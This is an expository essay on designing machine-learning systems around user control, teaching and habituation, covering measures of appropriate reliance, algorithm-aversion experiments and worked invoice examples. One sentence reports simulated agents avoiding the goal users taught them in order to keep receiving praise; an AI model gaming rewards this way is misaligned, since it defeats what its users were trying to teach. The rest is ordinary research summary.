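# User control, teaching and habituation in the design of machine learning systems

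## Why machine learning changes the rules of interface design

A machine learning system is a computer program that gets most of its behaviour from patterns in data. Programmers write ordinary software as explicit rules, but for a spam filter, film recommender, chatbot or coding assistant they write a training procedure that derives the behaviour from examples. Users usually have some control over such a system, meaning they can change, stop, limit or undo what it does, for example by changing a setting, rejecting a suggestion or pressing stop. They can also teach it by giving it labels, corrections, reasons or instructions meant to change its later behaviour. Users also show what psychologists call habituation, the weakening of a response to a stimulus after repeated exposure. A user who has approved ninety-nine harmless requests, for example, may barely look at the hundredth.

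Trust and reliance are different. Trust is a person's attitude that a system will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is whether the person accepts, changes, checks or ignores an output. Someone can like a system, trust it and use it every day while accepting its mistakes along with its good answers. Appropriate reliance means accepting outputs when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong. Researchers have to measure it case by case, and it is harder to design for than popularity.

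### Designing around the user

Most advice on interfaces starts from human-centred design. *Ergonomics of human-system interaction*, a page from the British standards body BSI, describes it as an approach that makes systems usable and useful by focusing on users, their needs and their requirements. The principles in the international standard (ISO, 2019) are to understand users, their tasks and their surroundings, involve users throughout, let evaluation with them drive the design, and repeat the process. A team building appointment software for a clinic would watch the receptionists at work and notice that the phone rings while they type. It would sketch a screen, ask the receptionists to book some patients with it, see where they went wrong, then revise the design and test it again.

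Teams that build with machine learning often develop the AI component before they consider how people will use it, according to *Human-AI Guidelines in Practice* (2022). This has produced systems that do not fit human needs, such as a biased photo-cropping feature on social media. Considering users first would help, but a deeper problem would remain. User tests assume that the product will behave afterward much as it did during the test, which designers of ordinary software rarely had to state.

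### What a learned system does differently

A learned system's output is an estimate, and some estimates are wrong even when every part of the program works as its makers intended. The same request can bring different results on different days or for different people. Behaviour also changes when the system takes in new data or when the maker releases a new version. The difference from ordinary programs is large, but partly one of degree, since ordinary programs also have bugs and updates that move the buttons around.

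*Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019), a Microsoft-led paper that condenses more than 150 design recommendations into 18 guidelines, gives everyday examples of behaviour that conflicts with established principles of interface design. An autocomplete feature suggests different words after an update to its language model. A search engine returns different pages to two people because it personalises results. A recognition system fails when the lighting changes in a way its user would not notice. Amershi and colleagues observe that such behaviour can confuse users and lead them to abandon the product.

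A mail filter shows the conflict on a small scale. Suppose a tenant is waiting to hear from a new landlord. The landlord's message comes from an unfamiliar address, contains bank details and asks for a deposit by Friday, all of which are common in fraud. The filter calculates a 0.94 probability that the message is junk. This is above its threshold of 0.90, so it moves the message to a folder the tenant rarely opens.

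The filter is inconsistent, since it let through the landlord's previous message, which was worded only a little differently. It is also unpredictable. If the tenant had written her own rule ("put everything from this address in that folder"), she could have told in advance what it would do, but she cannot foresee which messages the filter will hide. She can undo the mistake by dragging the message back only if she knows it is missing, and if she finds it on Saturday, she has already missed Friday's deadline. She also cannot tell whether her correction will change how the filter treats the next message.

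In this example, letting junk into the inbox is a nuisance, but hiding a wanted message may mean the tenant loses her flat. She sees every piece of junk that gets through and almost none of the wanted mail the filter hides, so her daily experience will make the filter look safer than it is.

### Adviser, filter, assistant, agent

How such an error reaches a person depends on the system's role. An adviser, such as a program that forecasts sales or suggests a diagnosis, gives a recommendation and the user makes the decision, so someone at least sees a wrong output. A filter sorts or hides things before anyone sees them. An assistant produces something on request, such as a draft letter or a summary, and its mistakes appear in otherwise usable work. Products can combine these roles. A mail program may filter the inbox, draft replies and advise on which to send first.

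An agent is an AI system that takes actions on a user's behalf, such as running commands or editing files. Some of its errors, such as deleting a folder or sending a payment by mistake, are hard to undo. Designers therefore often have the agent show a permission prompt, which asks the user to approve or refuse a single action before it happens.

Cohoon (2026), a user experience researcher at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, applies usability rules from 1990 to chatbots and agents. One rule is that designers should help people foresee the consequences of an action. She finds that coding agents do this with a diff, which shows the programmer the lines to be added and removed before they accept a change. She connects another rule, which calls for "clearly marked exits", with the stop button and with version control, which lets people return to earlier versions of the code. These measures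 take effort to use, though. One of the researchers and technologists Cohoon interviewed had tired of iterating and reviewing, and thought it might be easier to do the job alone.

### How the question arose

Researchers argued about handing work to software long before agents could edit code. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from the best-known exchange, which took place at two conferences early that year. Ben Shneiderman, of the University of Maryland, spoke for direct manipulation, his 1982 term for interfaces in which people point at visible objects, act in quick reversible steps and see the result at once. His FilmFinder plotted about 1,500 films by year and popularity and let users filter them with sliders. He also showed a plot of 4,700 young offenders in which an odd set of lines turned out to be drug arrests, all made in one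 county on one day. He argued that people can spot such a pattern in a tenth of a second, and that it would be hard to program an agent to anticipate it.

Pattie Maes, of the MIT Media Laboratory, argued for software agents. She defined them as programs that are personalised to one user, take initiative, keep running while the user does other things, and adapt as the user's interests change. Her definition is wider than the current one. It included Letizia, a program from her laboratory that looked ahead through web links and pointed out pages its user might like. Today Letizia would be called an adviser rather than an agent. Kasbah is closer to a present-day agent. A student could tell it to sell a second-hand CD, ask $12, go no lower than $9 and take up to two months, and it would negotiate in a marketplace on the student's behalf.

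She argued for delegation because the web was too large and changeable to lay out on a screen, most new users had no training, and people had more and more to keep track of. She said she would still want a mechanic even if she had a perfect interface for repairing her car engine.

Shneiderman wanted people to be able to predict what a system would do so that they could take responsibility for how they used it. He said that when operators in cockpits and control rooms are unsure what an automatic system will do, they switch it off in an emergency, even if it could have helped. His example illustrates that unpredictability can cause not only overreliance but also underreliance, the term researchers now use for rejecting correct outputs.

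By the end of the debate, Maes and Shneiderman agreed on a good deal. Maes held that agents complement a good interface and that users must be able to understand and bypass them. Shneiderman conceded "half a point", accepting that adaptive algorithms could work out of sight, as they do in a car engine, provided that what the user sees and uses stays predictable. Two problems remained. Maes said that she had chosen applications in which errors do little harm, such as suggesting an unwanted web page, but that defence does not cover an agent with access to someone's files. Both speakers also switched freely between having control and feeling in control, although a slider can make users feel in control without improving their decisions. Shneiderman's closing request is relevant to this distinction, because he asked for studies of real users' performance on realistic tasks, with satisfaction as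 a secondary measure.

Horvitz (1999), a researcher at Microsoft, tried to join the two camps in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. "Mixed initiative" means that either the user or the software can take the next step. His twelve principles include that a system should take account of its uncertainty about the user's goals, ask when the uncertainty matters, be easy to start and dismiss, and do less but do it correctly when in doubt. His example was LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft's Outlook mail program. It read an incoming message, estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something, and could open the calendar with an appointment filled in. If it could not find a definite day and time, it showed the relevant week and left the rest to the user.

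The decision to act followed from expected value. Let p be the probability that the user wants the action. Let B be the benefit of acting over waiting when the user does want it, and C the loss from acting over waiting when the user does not. Acting and waiting come out equal at

p* = C / (B + C)

and the system should act only when p is above p*. For the tenant's filter, suppose that hiding a wanted message does nine times as much harm as hiding a junk message does good. The threshold is then 9/10, and the landlord's message at 0.94 goes over it. The filter followed the best available policy and still hid the message. If its probabilities are accurate, about six in every hundred messages with that score will be ones the user wanted.

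Horvitz then added asking as an option, which gives two thresholds. Suppose the right choice is worth 1, the wrong choice 0, and a question 0.9 whatever the answer, because it takes a little attention. The system should do nothing when p is below 0.1, act when p is above 0.9, and ask in between. A permission prompt is a question of this kind, but the figure of 0.9 assumes that the user reads the prompt. If the user says yes to everything, asking catches no errors and still interrupts the user, so it is worth less than acting without asking at every value of p.

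LookOut let users set the thresholds and continued to learn from how they handled their mail. Horvitz offered a method and a working prototype. He collected data from several users on how long they liked to read a message before help appeared, but reported no comparison of people working with and without LookOut.

*Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) made the case for studying the users themselves in interactive machine learning, where a person gives a system some input, sees the model change at once, and responds to the result. The paper contrasted this with a project on protein structures, in which specialists grouped the proteins by computer, met biochemists to hear what was wrong, then adjusted the parameters and brought a new grouping to the next meeting. The specialists found this so slow that they built tools for exploring many groupings in one sitting.

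Bringing users into the loop exposed assumptions that engineers had made about people. In active learning, the system chooses which examples a person should label, and engineers had treated that person as an oracle that would answer any number of questions. When people taught a robot this way, its constant questions annoyed them, and some reported that they would "turn their brain off" or lose track of what they were teaching. In other experiments, people trained simulated agents with rewards and gave more praise than criticism. This led many agents to avoid the goal their users were teaching, because the agents added up future rewards and reaching the goal would end the task and the praise.

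The 2014 article by Amershi and colleagues also describes a study in which people training an image classifier could undo steps and return to earlier versions. They ended with better models in the same amount of time. A participant who lacked these tools compared the work to typing without a backspace key. But Amershi and colleagues warned that more control and more transparency do not automatically produce better systems, and that some users may not want them. Most of the studies they gathered measured the trained model's accuracy or the user's satisfaction, neither of which shows whether the user could afterwards tell the model's good answers from its bad ones.

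This history leaves open three questions about reliance. When people can adjust or overrule a system, do they use that control to correct its errors, or do they mainly become more willing to use the system? Does teaching a system help people understand where it fails, or does it only make them more confident in something they helped to make? After people have seen the same kind of output or the same prompt many times, do they accept it because the system has proved reliable, or because they have stopped paying attention?

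## Appropriate reliance and how it is measured

Whether control, teaching or familiarity helps people depends on which outputs they accept and what they would have decided alone. Trust questionnaires and usage counts measure neither, so researchers need separate measures of reliance.

### Trust, reliance and agreement

The usual definition of trust comes from John Lee and Katrina See's *Trust in Automation* (2004). The full definition requires both uncertainty and vulnerability, meaning that the person has something to lose. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023) note in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* that people with nothing to lose can cooperate without trust. This complicates online experiments, where a wrong answer may cost a participant only a few cents.

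Trustworthiness is a property of the system, but people can trust an unreliable system or distrust a reliable one. Trust calibration means adjusting trust based on evidence of the system's reliability.

Reliance is behaviour, so an observer can record it. Trust makes reliance more likely but does not determine it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a client who distrusts a bank adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option. Self-confidence also affects reliance. Visser and colleagues cite a 1994 finding by Lee and Moray that operators did not use automation when they trusted it less than they trusted themselves. Two people who trust a system equally may therefore use it differently because one is more confident in their own skill.

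Questionnaires about trust are a weak guide to how much people rely on AI. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' answers about trusting and believing an AI system correlated with how often they followed its advice at r = 0.425. The answers therefore accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often participants followed the advice.

Adoption and agreement both differ from reliance. Adoption is the decision to use a system at all, and it does not show whether the person relied on any particular output. Agreement means that the person's final answer matches the system's, which can happen without the system influencing the person. A doctor who has already diagnosed pneumonia agrees with a program that suggests pneumonia, but she would have given the same answer without it.

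Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguished misuse of automation, which is relying on it too much, from disuse, which is neglecting it when it would help. For single outputs, accepting a wrong one is called overreliance and rejecting a correct one is called underreliance. Visser and colleagues argue that raising trust remedies only disuse. Lowering trust would reduce misuse, but people would also reject more good advice. They need to be able to spot reasons not to rely on a system in a particular case. Visser and colleagues suggest treating distrust as a separate attitude from trust, so that a person could expect a system to be useful and still watch it closely. They acknowledge that few empirical studies have tested this idea.

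### Two ratios

Schemmer and colleagues measure reliance by having people answer twice, a method from research on how people take advice from one another. Participants answer alone, see the AI's advice, then give a final answer. The measure leaves out cases in which the first answer already matched the advice, because an observer cannot tell whether those people relied on the system or on themselves. The remaining cases give two ratios, each running from 0 to 1:

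- Relative AI reliance = cases in which the person switched to the AI's right answer ÷ all cases in which the person was first wrong and the AI right.
- Relative self-reliance = cases in which the person kept their own right answer ÷ all cases in which the person was first right and the AI wrong.

Suppose a clerk checks invoices with a program that recommends paying or holding each one. For 30 invoices, she first wants to hold the invoice and the program recommends paying it. The program is right about the 20 that are genuine, and she is right about the 10 that are fraudulent. She changes her mind and pays 15 of the genuine invoices (15/20 = 0.75) and still holds 4 of the fraudulent ones (4/10 = 0.40), so she makes the right decision on 19 of the 30.

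A less careful colleague starts with the same thirty opinions. He accepts the program's advice on 19 of the 20 genuine invoices (0.95) and keeps his own opinion on 1 of the 10 fraudulent ones (0.10). That makes 20 right decisions, the same number as someone who paid all thirty invoices without reading them. His accuracy is slightly higher than hers, and he ends in agreement with the program 28 times to her 21, but he has paid nine fraudulent invoices to her six.

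| | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Ends in agreement | Right, of 30 | Cost if fraud is the expensive mistake | Cost if delay is the expensive mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful clerk | 0.75 | 0.40 | 21 | 19 | £6,250 | £5,300 |
| Less careful clerk | 0.95 | 0.10 | 28 | 20 | £9,050 | £1,450 |
| Accepts everything | 1.00 | 0.00 | 30 | 20 | £10,000 | £500 |
| Rejects everything | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 10 | £1,000 | £20,000 |

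The last two columns show the results if paying a fraudulent invoice loses £1,000 and delaying a genuine one costs £50. The careful clerk's mistakes now cost less than her colleague's. He delays four fewer genuine invoices than she does but pays three more frauds, so her record is better whenever a fraud costs more than 4/3 as much as a delay. At these costs, though, both clerks would have done better to ignore the program in all of these disagreements. By Horvitz's formula for when to act, paying makes sense only if an invoice has at least a 95% chance of being genuine, and only two-thirds of the invoices in these disagreements are genuine.

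If the payments are instead emergency grants, where delaying a genuine one does £1,000 of harm and paying a false claim loses £50, the less careful clerk does much better, and accepting everything is better still. The ratios are the same in both situations. They describe what people did with the advice, but whether they acted well also depends on the costs.

Schemmer and colleagues tested the measure on 200 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Everyone saw the AI's verdict, and half also saw which words had influenced it. The researchers picked the 16 reviews so that the AI was right on half of them. Relative AI reliance was 38.9% among people who saw the words and 29.6% among those who didn't, a difference at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05). Average trust was nearly the same in both groups, at 4.40 and 4.45 on a seven-point scale,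 so the difference in reliance would not have shown up in a trust questionnaire.

Relative self-reliance fell from 71.9% to 69.5%, but the fall was not statistically significant, and Schemmer and colleagues concluded that people had not simply become more willing to follow the AI. The data are consistent with this conclusion but do not establish it. Each figure has a margin of about three points, so a small increase in willingness to follow the AI could easily go undetected.

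*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes a similar result more cautiously. Written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. When the advice was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, which is not a significant difference. The effect of explanations on how often participants followed advice did not measurably differ between right and wrong advice, so the gain is not evidence that they had become better at telling the two apart.

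In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) note two problems with the two-answer procedure. In many real tasks, people see the recommendation before they have formed an opinion, and asking for a first answer may make them cling to it. The ratios also leave out mistakes that the person and the system share. If a clerk decides to pay a fraudulent invoice and the program recommends the same, the invoice is paid but neither ratio changes.

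### How much people rely and how well they choose

People who accept the same share of advice can differ widely in accuracy. Schoeffer and colleagues give the example of a person who accepts seven of ten yes-or-no recommendations, where seven of the ten are right. If the person accepts the seven right ones and rejects the rest, every final decision is right. If the person accepts all three wrong ones and only four right ones, accuracy falls to 40%. Someone who cannot tell right from wrong advice and accepts 70% of it at random can expect 58% accuracy, which is less than the 70% from accepting everything.

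Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance leads to contradictory diagnoses because it mixes the amount of reliance with the ability to choose. The careful clerk is an example. She is right 19 times with the program and 10 times without it, but the program alone is right 20 times, which suggests that she should rely on it more. Yet six of her eleven mistakes came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that she should rely on it less.

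Guo and colleagues define the reliance level as the probability that a person adopts the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own. They then compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and draws the best conclusions from it. Scores can be in right answers, money or any other payoff, so the method can take account of unequal costs. It uses four quantities:

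- R₀, the baseline, is the better of always following the AI and always following the human.
- R, the benchmark, is the ideal decision-maker's score when free to choose case by case.
- Rᵐ is the ideal decision-maker's score when held to the same reliance level as the real person.
- B is the real person's score.

The most that case-by-case choice can add is Δ = R − R₀. The person's shortfall then splits into two parts:

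reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / Δ

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / Δ

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too seldom. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases.

If each right decision by the clerks counts as 1 and a perfect reader could tell every genuine invoice from every fraudulent one, then R₀ is 20, R is 30 and Δ is 10. The careful clerk accepted 21 recommendations. An ideal decision-maker who had to accept 21 would take the 20 right ones and one wrong one, and score 29. Her reliance loss is therefore (30 − 29)/10 = 0.1, and her discrimination loss is (29 − 19)/10 = 1.0. Her colleague accepted 28, for which the best possible score is 22, so his reliance loss is 0.8 and his discrimination loss is 0.2.

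Although their accuracy is almost the same, they need different help. She accepts about the right number of recommendations but picks the wrong ones, so she would gain from learning what the program's mistakes look like. He accepts so many that even choosing perfectly which ones to reject could add only two right decisions. He first has to accept fewer, and will then also need to know which ones to reject.

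Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments in this way. One, by Lai and Tan, also used fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from consulting them, so the experiment could hardly have shown people improving on the AI.

In another study, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The researchers suspected that explanations had brought no gain because they made people rely too much on the AI. The reanalysis found that people relied on it more than was ideal, but this hurt their performance little. Most of the loss came from choosing the wrong questions on which to accept its answers, and reminding people that the AI is sometimes wrong would do little to fix that.

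In the remaining experiment, Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who answered before seeing the AI's prediction had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss than those who saw it straight away. This complicates the use of Schemmer and colleagues' ratios, which require people to answer first, because doing so can change how they rely on the advice.

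These results depend on how researchers estimate the ideal score. When every case is a different text, an ideal decision-maker fitted to the experiment's own data in effect knows the answers. This sets the benchmark too high and can exaggerate discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they used a more conservative benchmark. Their method assumes a choice between two answers, so it does not apply to a forecaster who settles on a number between her own and the AI's.

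### What studies measure in practice

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed how researchers measure appropriate reliance. From 729 search results, they kept 22 studies with an objective measure of appropriate reliance, overreliance or underreliance. They excluded studies that recorded only accuracy, agreement or changes of mind, so their counts describe the more careful part of the field.

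Even there, the most common measure was accuracy, used in 16 studies. Thirteen measured overreliance and only eight measured underreliance. Ten used relative AI reliance and nine relative self-reliance. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported the switch fraction, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines as the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the system's answer. The switch fraction includes both good and bad changes of mind. It is 0.70 for the careful clerk and 0.93 for her colleague.

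Twenty of the 22 studies also used questionnaires. Eight included questions about confidence, five used a scale for trust in automation and four included a trust rating. Raees and Papangelis conclude that such answers do not show whether people rely on a system appropriately.

The studies also differ in what they count. Ten follow what the review calls the traditional view, which is based only on the advice and the final decision, so they count a mistake that the person and the AI share as overreliance. Another ten follow Schemmer and colleagues, who leave such cases out. The last two use a scheme by Cabitza and colleagues to assess whether the technology's influence on people did good or harm.

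The same counts can give different rates of overreliance, depending on the denominator. The review's formula divides the number of right answers that people gave up for wrong advice by the number of all initial disagreements, which gives the careful clerk a rate of 6/30, or 20%. Dividing instead by the number of times she received wrong advice gives 6/10, or 60%. Adding more cases of good advice would lower the 20% figure without any change in how she handles bad advice.

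Twenty of the studies used lay people or crowd workers, and seven simulated the AI. Raees and Papangelis found little research on reliance over repeated use, or on people who can adjust or contest the advice. The standard measures therefore come mostly from brief sessions in which participants could only accept or overrule the system's advice.

The measures also require a known right answer, which a drafted letter or a summary often lacks. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) adapts the two ratios to advice from large language models. It counts rejecting the advice as correct if following it would not have improved the result. This works when researchers can score the results. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out that there may be no single correct answer for personal and moral advice. Neither ratio has a clear meaning in those cases.

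### A system that is almost always right

Suppose a clerk accepts every recommendation from a program that is right 99.9% of the time. Over 10,000 invoices, the program wrongly approves ten fraudulent ones that she would have held on her own judgement. She pays all ten, so her relative self-reliance is 0, the worst possible score. Yet she decides correctly on the other 9,990 invoices, and hardly anyone could match that accuracy alone.

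According to Schemmer and colleagues, Wang and colleagues (2008) considered a milder version, in which automation is right 99% of the time and the person 50%, and thought it appropriate always to rely on the automation. Schemmer and colleagues agree if the errors are random, because then nobody can pick them out. Schoeffer and colleagues show that, for yes-or-no decisions, a person can beat a system that is right a% of the time only by accepting more than (2a − 100)% of its recommendations. The clerk's system is right 99.9% of the time, so she must accept more than 99.8%. If she rejects 20 of the 10,000, she can at best catch the ten frauds and delay ten genuine invoices, which leaves her with 9,990 right decisions, the same number as if she had accepted every recommendation.

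Accepting everything is a poor policy when the program's errors are systematic, even if its overall accuracy is the same. Suppose that all ten frauds are among fifty invoices in foreign currencies. The program is still right 99.9% of the time overall, but only 80% of the time on those fifty. A clerk who studies them closely, catches eight frauds and wrongly holds three genuine invoices makes five mistakes instead of ten.

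The cost of each mistake also matters. A clerk who read all 10,000 invoices, caught eight of the ten frauds and wrongly delayed 60 genuine invoices would make 62 mistakes, compared with ten for the clerk who accepts everything. But if each missed fraud costs £1,000 and each delay costs £50, her mistakes would cost £5,000 and the other clerk's £10,000, before counting the time she spends checking.

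Guo and colleagues cite Fok and Weld's distinction between outcome-graded reliance, which judges each acceptance by whether the advice turned out to be right, and strategy-graded reliance, which judges it by what the person could reasonably expect beforehand. The clerk who accepts everything overrelied ten times by the outcome standard, but under the strategy standard she did nothing wrong if nobody could have spotted the errors and they did little harm. The case-by-case measure is still useful because it records the errors that got through, but a score of 0 does not prove that she should have behaved differently.

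This error rate also makes it hard to measure how well she resists wrong recommendations. If she handles 500 invoices in a month and errors are random, she has a 61% chance of receiving no wrong recommendations. Her relative self-reliance is then undefined, because it is zero divided by zero, and her record may be identical to that of a colleague who reads every line.

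## User control: its kinds, and its effect on willingness to use a system

Products usually let their users do more than accept or overrule an output. Suppose a café owner has a program that forecasts how many sandwiches she will sell tomorrow and then orders the bread. She might have four kinds of control over it:

- Outcome control is control over the final answer. The program forecasts 120 sandwiches, she knows that a coach party is coming, and she changes the figure to 160.
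- Process control is control over how the system makes the answer. She tells the program to take the weather into account, or picks one of two forecasting methods.
- Stopping and undoing apply to something the system has already started or finished. She cancels the bread order before the van leaves the bakery.
- Limits set in advance apply to answers that nobody has seen yet. She forbids the program to spend more than £200 a day on bread.

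These controls require different things of her. To adjust tomorrow's forecast well, she has to know something about tomorrow that the program doesn't. Choosing a method well requires knowing what makes forecasts good in general, and she will see the effect only over many days. Cancelling works if she notices the mistake in time, which the tenant had trouble doing with her mail filter. The spending limit protects her while she is asleep, but it blocks both mistaken orders and the big order she needs for a street festival.

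A user who changes a forecast exercises outcome control, and also teaches the program if it learns from the change. An agent's permission prompt gives the user outcome control over a single action. *The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration*, a workshop abstract, also counts the right to appeal against a prediction as outcome control, and describes process control as under-explored. Most experiments have tested only whether outcome control makes people willing to use a system at all.

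### Algorithm aversion

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) describes an earlier experiment in which people had to commit to either an algorithm's forecasts or a human's. Most people who knew nothing about the algorithm's record chose the algorithm. Those who had watched it make mistakes were much more likely to choose the human, even when they had also seen it outperform the human. In 2015 the researchers named this reluctance to use a superior but imperfect algorithm "algorithm aversion". One explanation they cite is that people expect an algorithm always to make some errors but believe a human might make none.

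*Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) lists five causes from a review of the research: false expectations of algorithms, a lack of perceived control, a poor fit with the way people think, weak incentives, and different ideas about what makes a decision rational. Giving people control directly addresses only the second.

Aversion is also far from universal. *Algorithmic appreciation or aversion* (2023) found that 451 participants across three preregistered tasks tended overall to favour algorithmic advice, though they were averse to it in some circumstances. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) summarises earlier research showing that older people and women tend to be more averse, people with more education tend to be less averse, and experts in a field often resist algorithms more than others do.

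Some researchers use the term "algorithm aversion" more loosely. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports an aeroplane identification task and counts every rejection of correct advice as algorithm aversion. The rate was 45.1% among the general public and 44.4% at West Point, the United States Military Academy, and in both groups it was higher than the rate of accepting wrong advice. This rate measures underreliance, which can occur without any dislike of algorithms, for example when someone rejects a correct answer because they misjudged the aeroplane.

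### A small right to adjust

Dietvorst and colleagues reasoned that people might accept an imperfect algorithm if they could step in when they thought it was wrong. They first tested this on 288 people in a university laboratory. Each participant read profiles of 20 real American high-school students and forecast each student's percentile on a standardised maths test, meaning the percentage of students who scored lower. A statistical model built on data from thousands of students made its forecasts from the same nine facts that the participants saw. The researchers told all participants that the model's average error was 17.5 percentiles. Participants earned a $5 bonus if their average error was within 5 percentiles, and the bonus fell by $1 for every further 5.

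Before they started, most participants had to choose between using only their own forecasts and using the model's. Some could not change the model's forecasts, some could move each one by up to 10 percentiles, and some could replace 10 of the 20 with any figure they liked. A separate group did not have to choose and saw every model forecast before entering their own.

In a second study, 816 people did the same task online for a bonus of up to 50 cents, with limits of 10, 5 or 2 percentiles. An earlier draft by Dietvorst and colleagues describes an online study in which 1,040 people ranked American states by their number of departing airline passengers, with help from a model whose predictions were off by 4.3 ranks on average.

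| Task | Changes allowed | Chose the model | Average error, against people who could change nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, laboratory | None | 32% | |
| | Each forecast by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | Smaller |
| | 10 of the 20 forecasts, by any amount | 73% | Smaller |
| Students, online | None | 47% | |
| | Each forecast by up to 10 percentiles | 71% | Smaller |
| | Each forecast by up to 5 percentiles | 71% | Smaller |
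| | Each forecast by up to 2 percentiles | 68% | Smaller |
| States, online | None | 47% | |
| | Each forecast by up to 5 ranks | 75% | Slightly smaller, not clearly significant (p = 0.097) |
| | 10 of the 20 forecasts, by any amount | 77% | About the same |

Nearly as many people chose the model when they could change its forecasts by up to 2 percentiles as when they could change them by up to 10. Those who chose it used only part of their allowance, changing forecasts by an average of 5.0 percentiles under the limit of 10, 2.6 under the limit of 5 and 1.3 under the limit of 2. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people wanted some control over the outcome but were largely insensitive to how much. Their data support this for fixed limits between 2 and 10 percentiles, the range they tested. However, with about 200 people in each group, the true difference in the share choosing the model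 between the loosest and tightest limits could be as large as 12 percentage points.

A tight limit on adjustments protects accuracy. If the model's forecast misses by e and a person moves it by at most L, the new error lies between e − L and e + L. Under the 2-percentile limit, people could lower the model's average error of 17.5 to no less than 15.5 or raise it to no more than 19.5. The groups with control made smaller errors mainly because more of their members used the model. Dietvorst and colleagues found no sign that people who could not adjust the forecasts were worse forecasters.

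Their third study, with 818 people online, separates the effect of using the model from the effect of adjusting its forecasts. In the first round of ten forecasts, everyone had to use the model. Half the participants had to submit its forecasts unchanged, a quarter could adjust each one by up to 10 percentiles, and a quarter could adjust freely. People who could adjust were more satisfied with the process, and equally satisfied whether or not their adjustments were limited. But free adjusters made significantly larger errors than people who submitted the model's forecasts unchanged, while limited adjusters did about as well as that group.

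Everyone then saw their results and chose a method for ten more forecasts. Of those who had been able to adjust the model's forecasts, 30% chose to use the model unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had been confined to it. Having had control seems to have made people more willing to give it up. But Dietvorst and colleagues point out that people confined to the model had made no forecasts of their own in the first round, so they had not yet learned how inaccurate their forecasts would have been.

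In the second round, average errors were 17.90 for people who chose limited adjustment, 18.20 for the model alone, 20.25 for free adjustment and 24.50 for people working alone. Participants chose their own methods, so part of the difference may come from differences between the people who chose each one. However, people randomly assigned a set of options that included limited adjustment also made smaller errors than people whose set included free adjustment instead.

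Another result from Dietvorst and colleagues casts doubt on the idea that people object to algorithms in particular. Letting participants adjust another person's forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share who chose to use them from 21% to 41%. For an algorithm's forecasts, the share rose from 46% to 69%, nearly the same increase. People may dislike committing themselves to any fallible adviser whose answers they cannot change.

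### What replications found

Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in a paper also called *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, repeated the test of outcome control and added process control, using participants from two online platforms. They only partly confirmed the earlier result and reported problems reproducing it. Letting people choose the algorithm that would learn from the data reduced aversion, but letting them change the input factors did not. People who had both outcome and process control were no more willing to use the model than people who had only one.

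This fits the idea that some control is enough, but it does not explain why choosing an algorithm should work and choosing inputs should not. In business forecasting, a partly similar case, letting forecasters choose the model can increase their satisfaction and reduce the changes they make afterwards, according to *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems*. Forecasters do not always find the best model, but they are often good at avoiding the worst ones. Letting people choose the method would therefore be useful as well as welcome, at least for people who know the field.

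*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which the original effect appeared more clearly. The researchers asked 280 people to forecast hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time. The average hour had 190 rentals, and participants were told that the model's forecasts were off by 80 on average. The share of people who chose the model rose from 51.1% when they could not change its forecasts to 73.9% when they could adjust each one by up to 50 bicycles.

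Half the participants also saw charts of how each factor affected the forecast. The model was chosen by 63.9% of those who saw the charts and 60.2% of those who didn't, which is not a significant difference. The experiment was too small to show whether the charts had a slight effect on accuracy. Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed 1,289 people to detect an effect of the size they saw.

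The average error was 128.3 bicycles for people who could change nothing, 109.5 for those with the 50-bicycle limit and 100.0 for those who could adjust freely. The difference between limited and free adjustment was not significant, so it is only weak evidence against the advice to keep adjustments small. Every free adjuster also saw the model's forecasts, while about a quarter of the limited group chose not to use the model and worked without them. Part of the free adjusters' advantage may therefore come from seeing the forecasts rather than from being free to change them.

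Bohlen and colleagues suggest that users can find and correct a model's shortcomings, because 67 of the 68 participants who beat the model had access to its predictions. But luck could produce much the same pattern. Someone who makes small random changes to the model's forecasts stays close to its accuracy, and over twenty forecasts will quite often finish slightly ahead of it. People who forecast without the model's predictions are usually too inaccurate to beat it by luck.

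All these studies use numerical forecasts and a single decision about whether to use a model. A person who asks a chatbot for a letter can rewrite any sentence or ask for another version, so they rarely have to choose between using the output unchanged and not using it at all. The percentages above cannot be applied to such tools.

### From more use to better decisions

When an algorithm forecasts better than people do, giving them control over it can improve their decisions by making them more willing to use it. But the changes they make must not worsen those decisions more than the wider use improves them. Designers often conclude from this research that control improves decisions, and this condition is easy to overlook.

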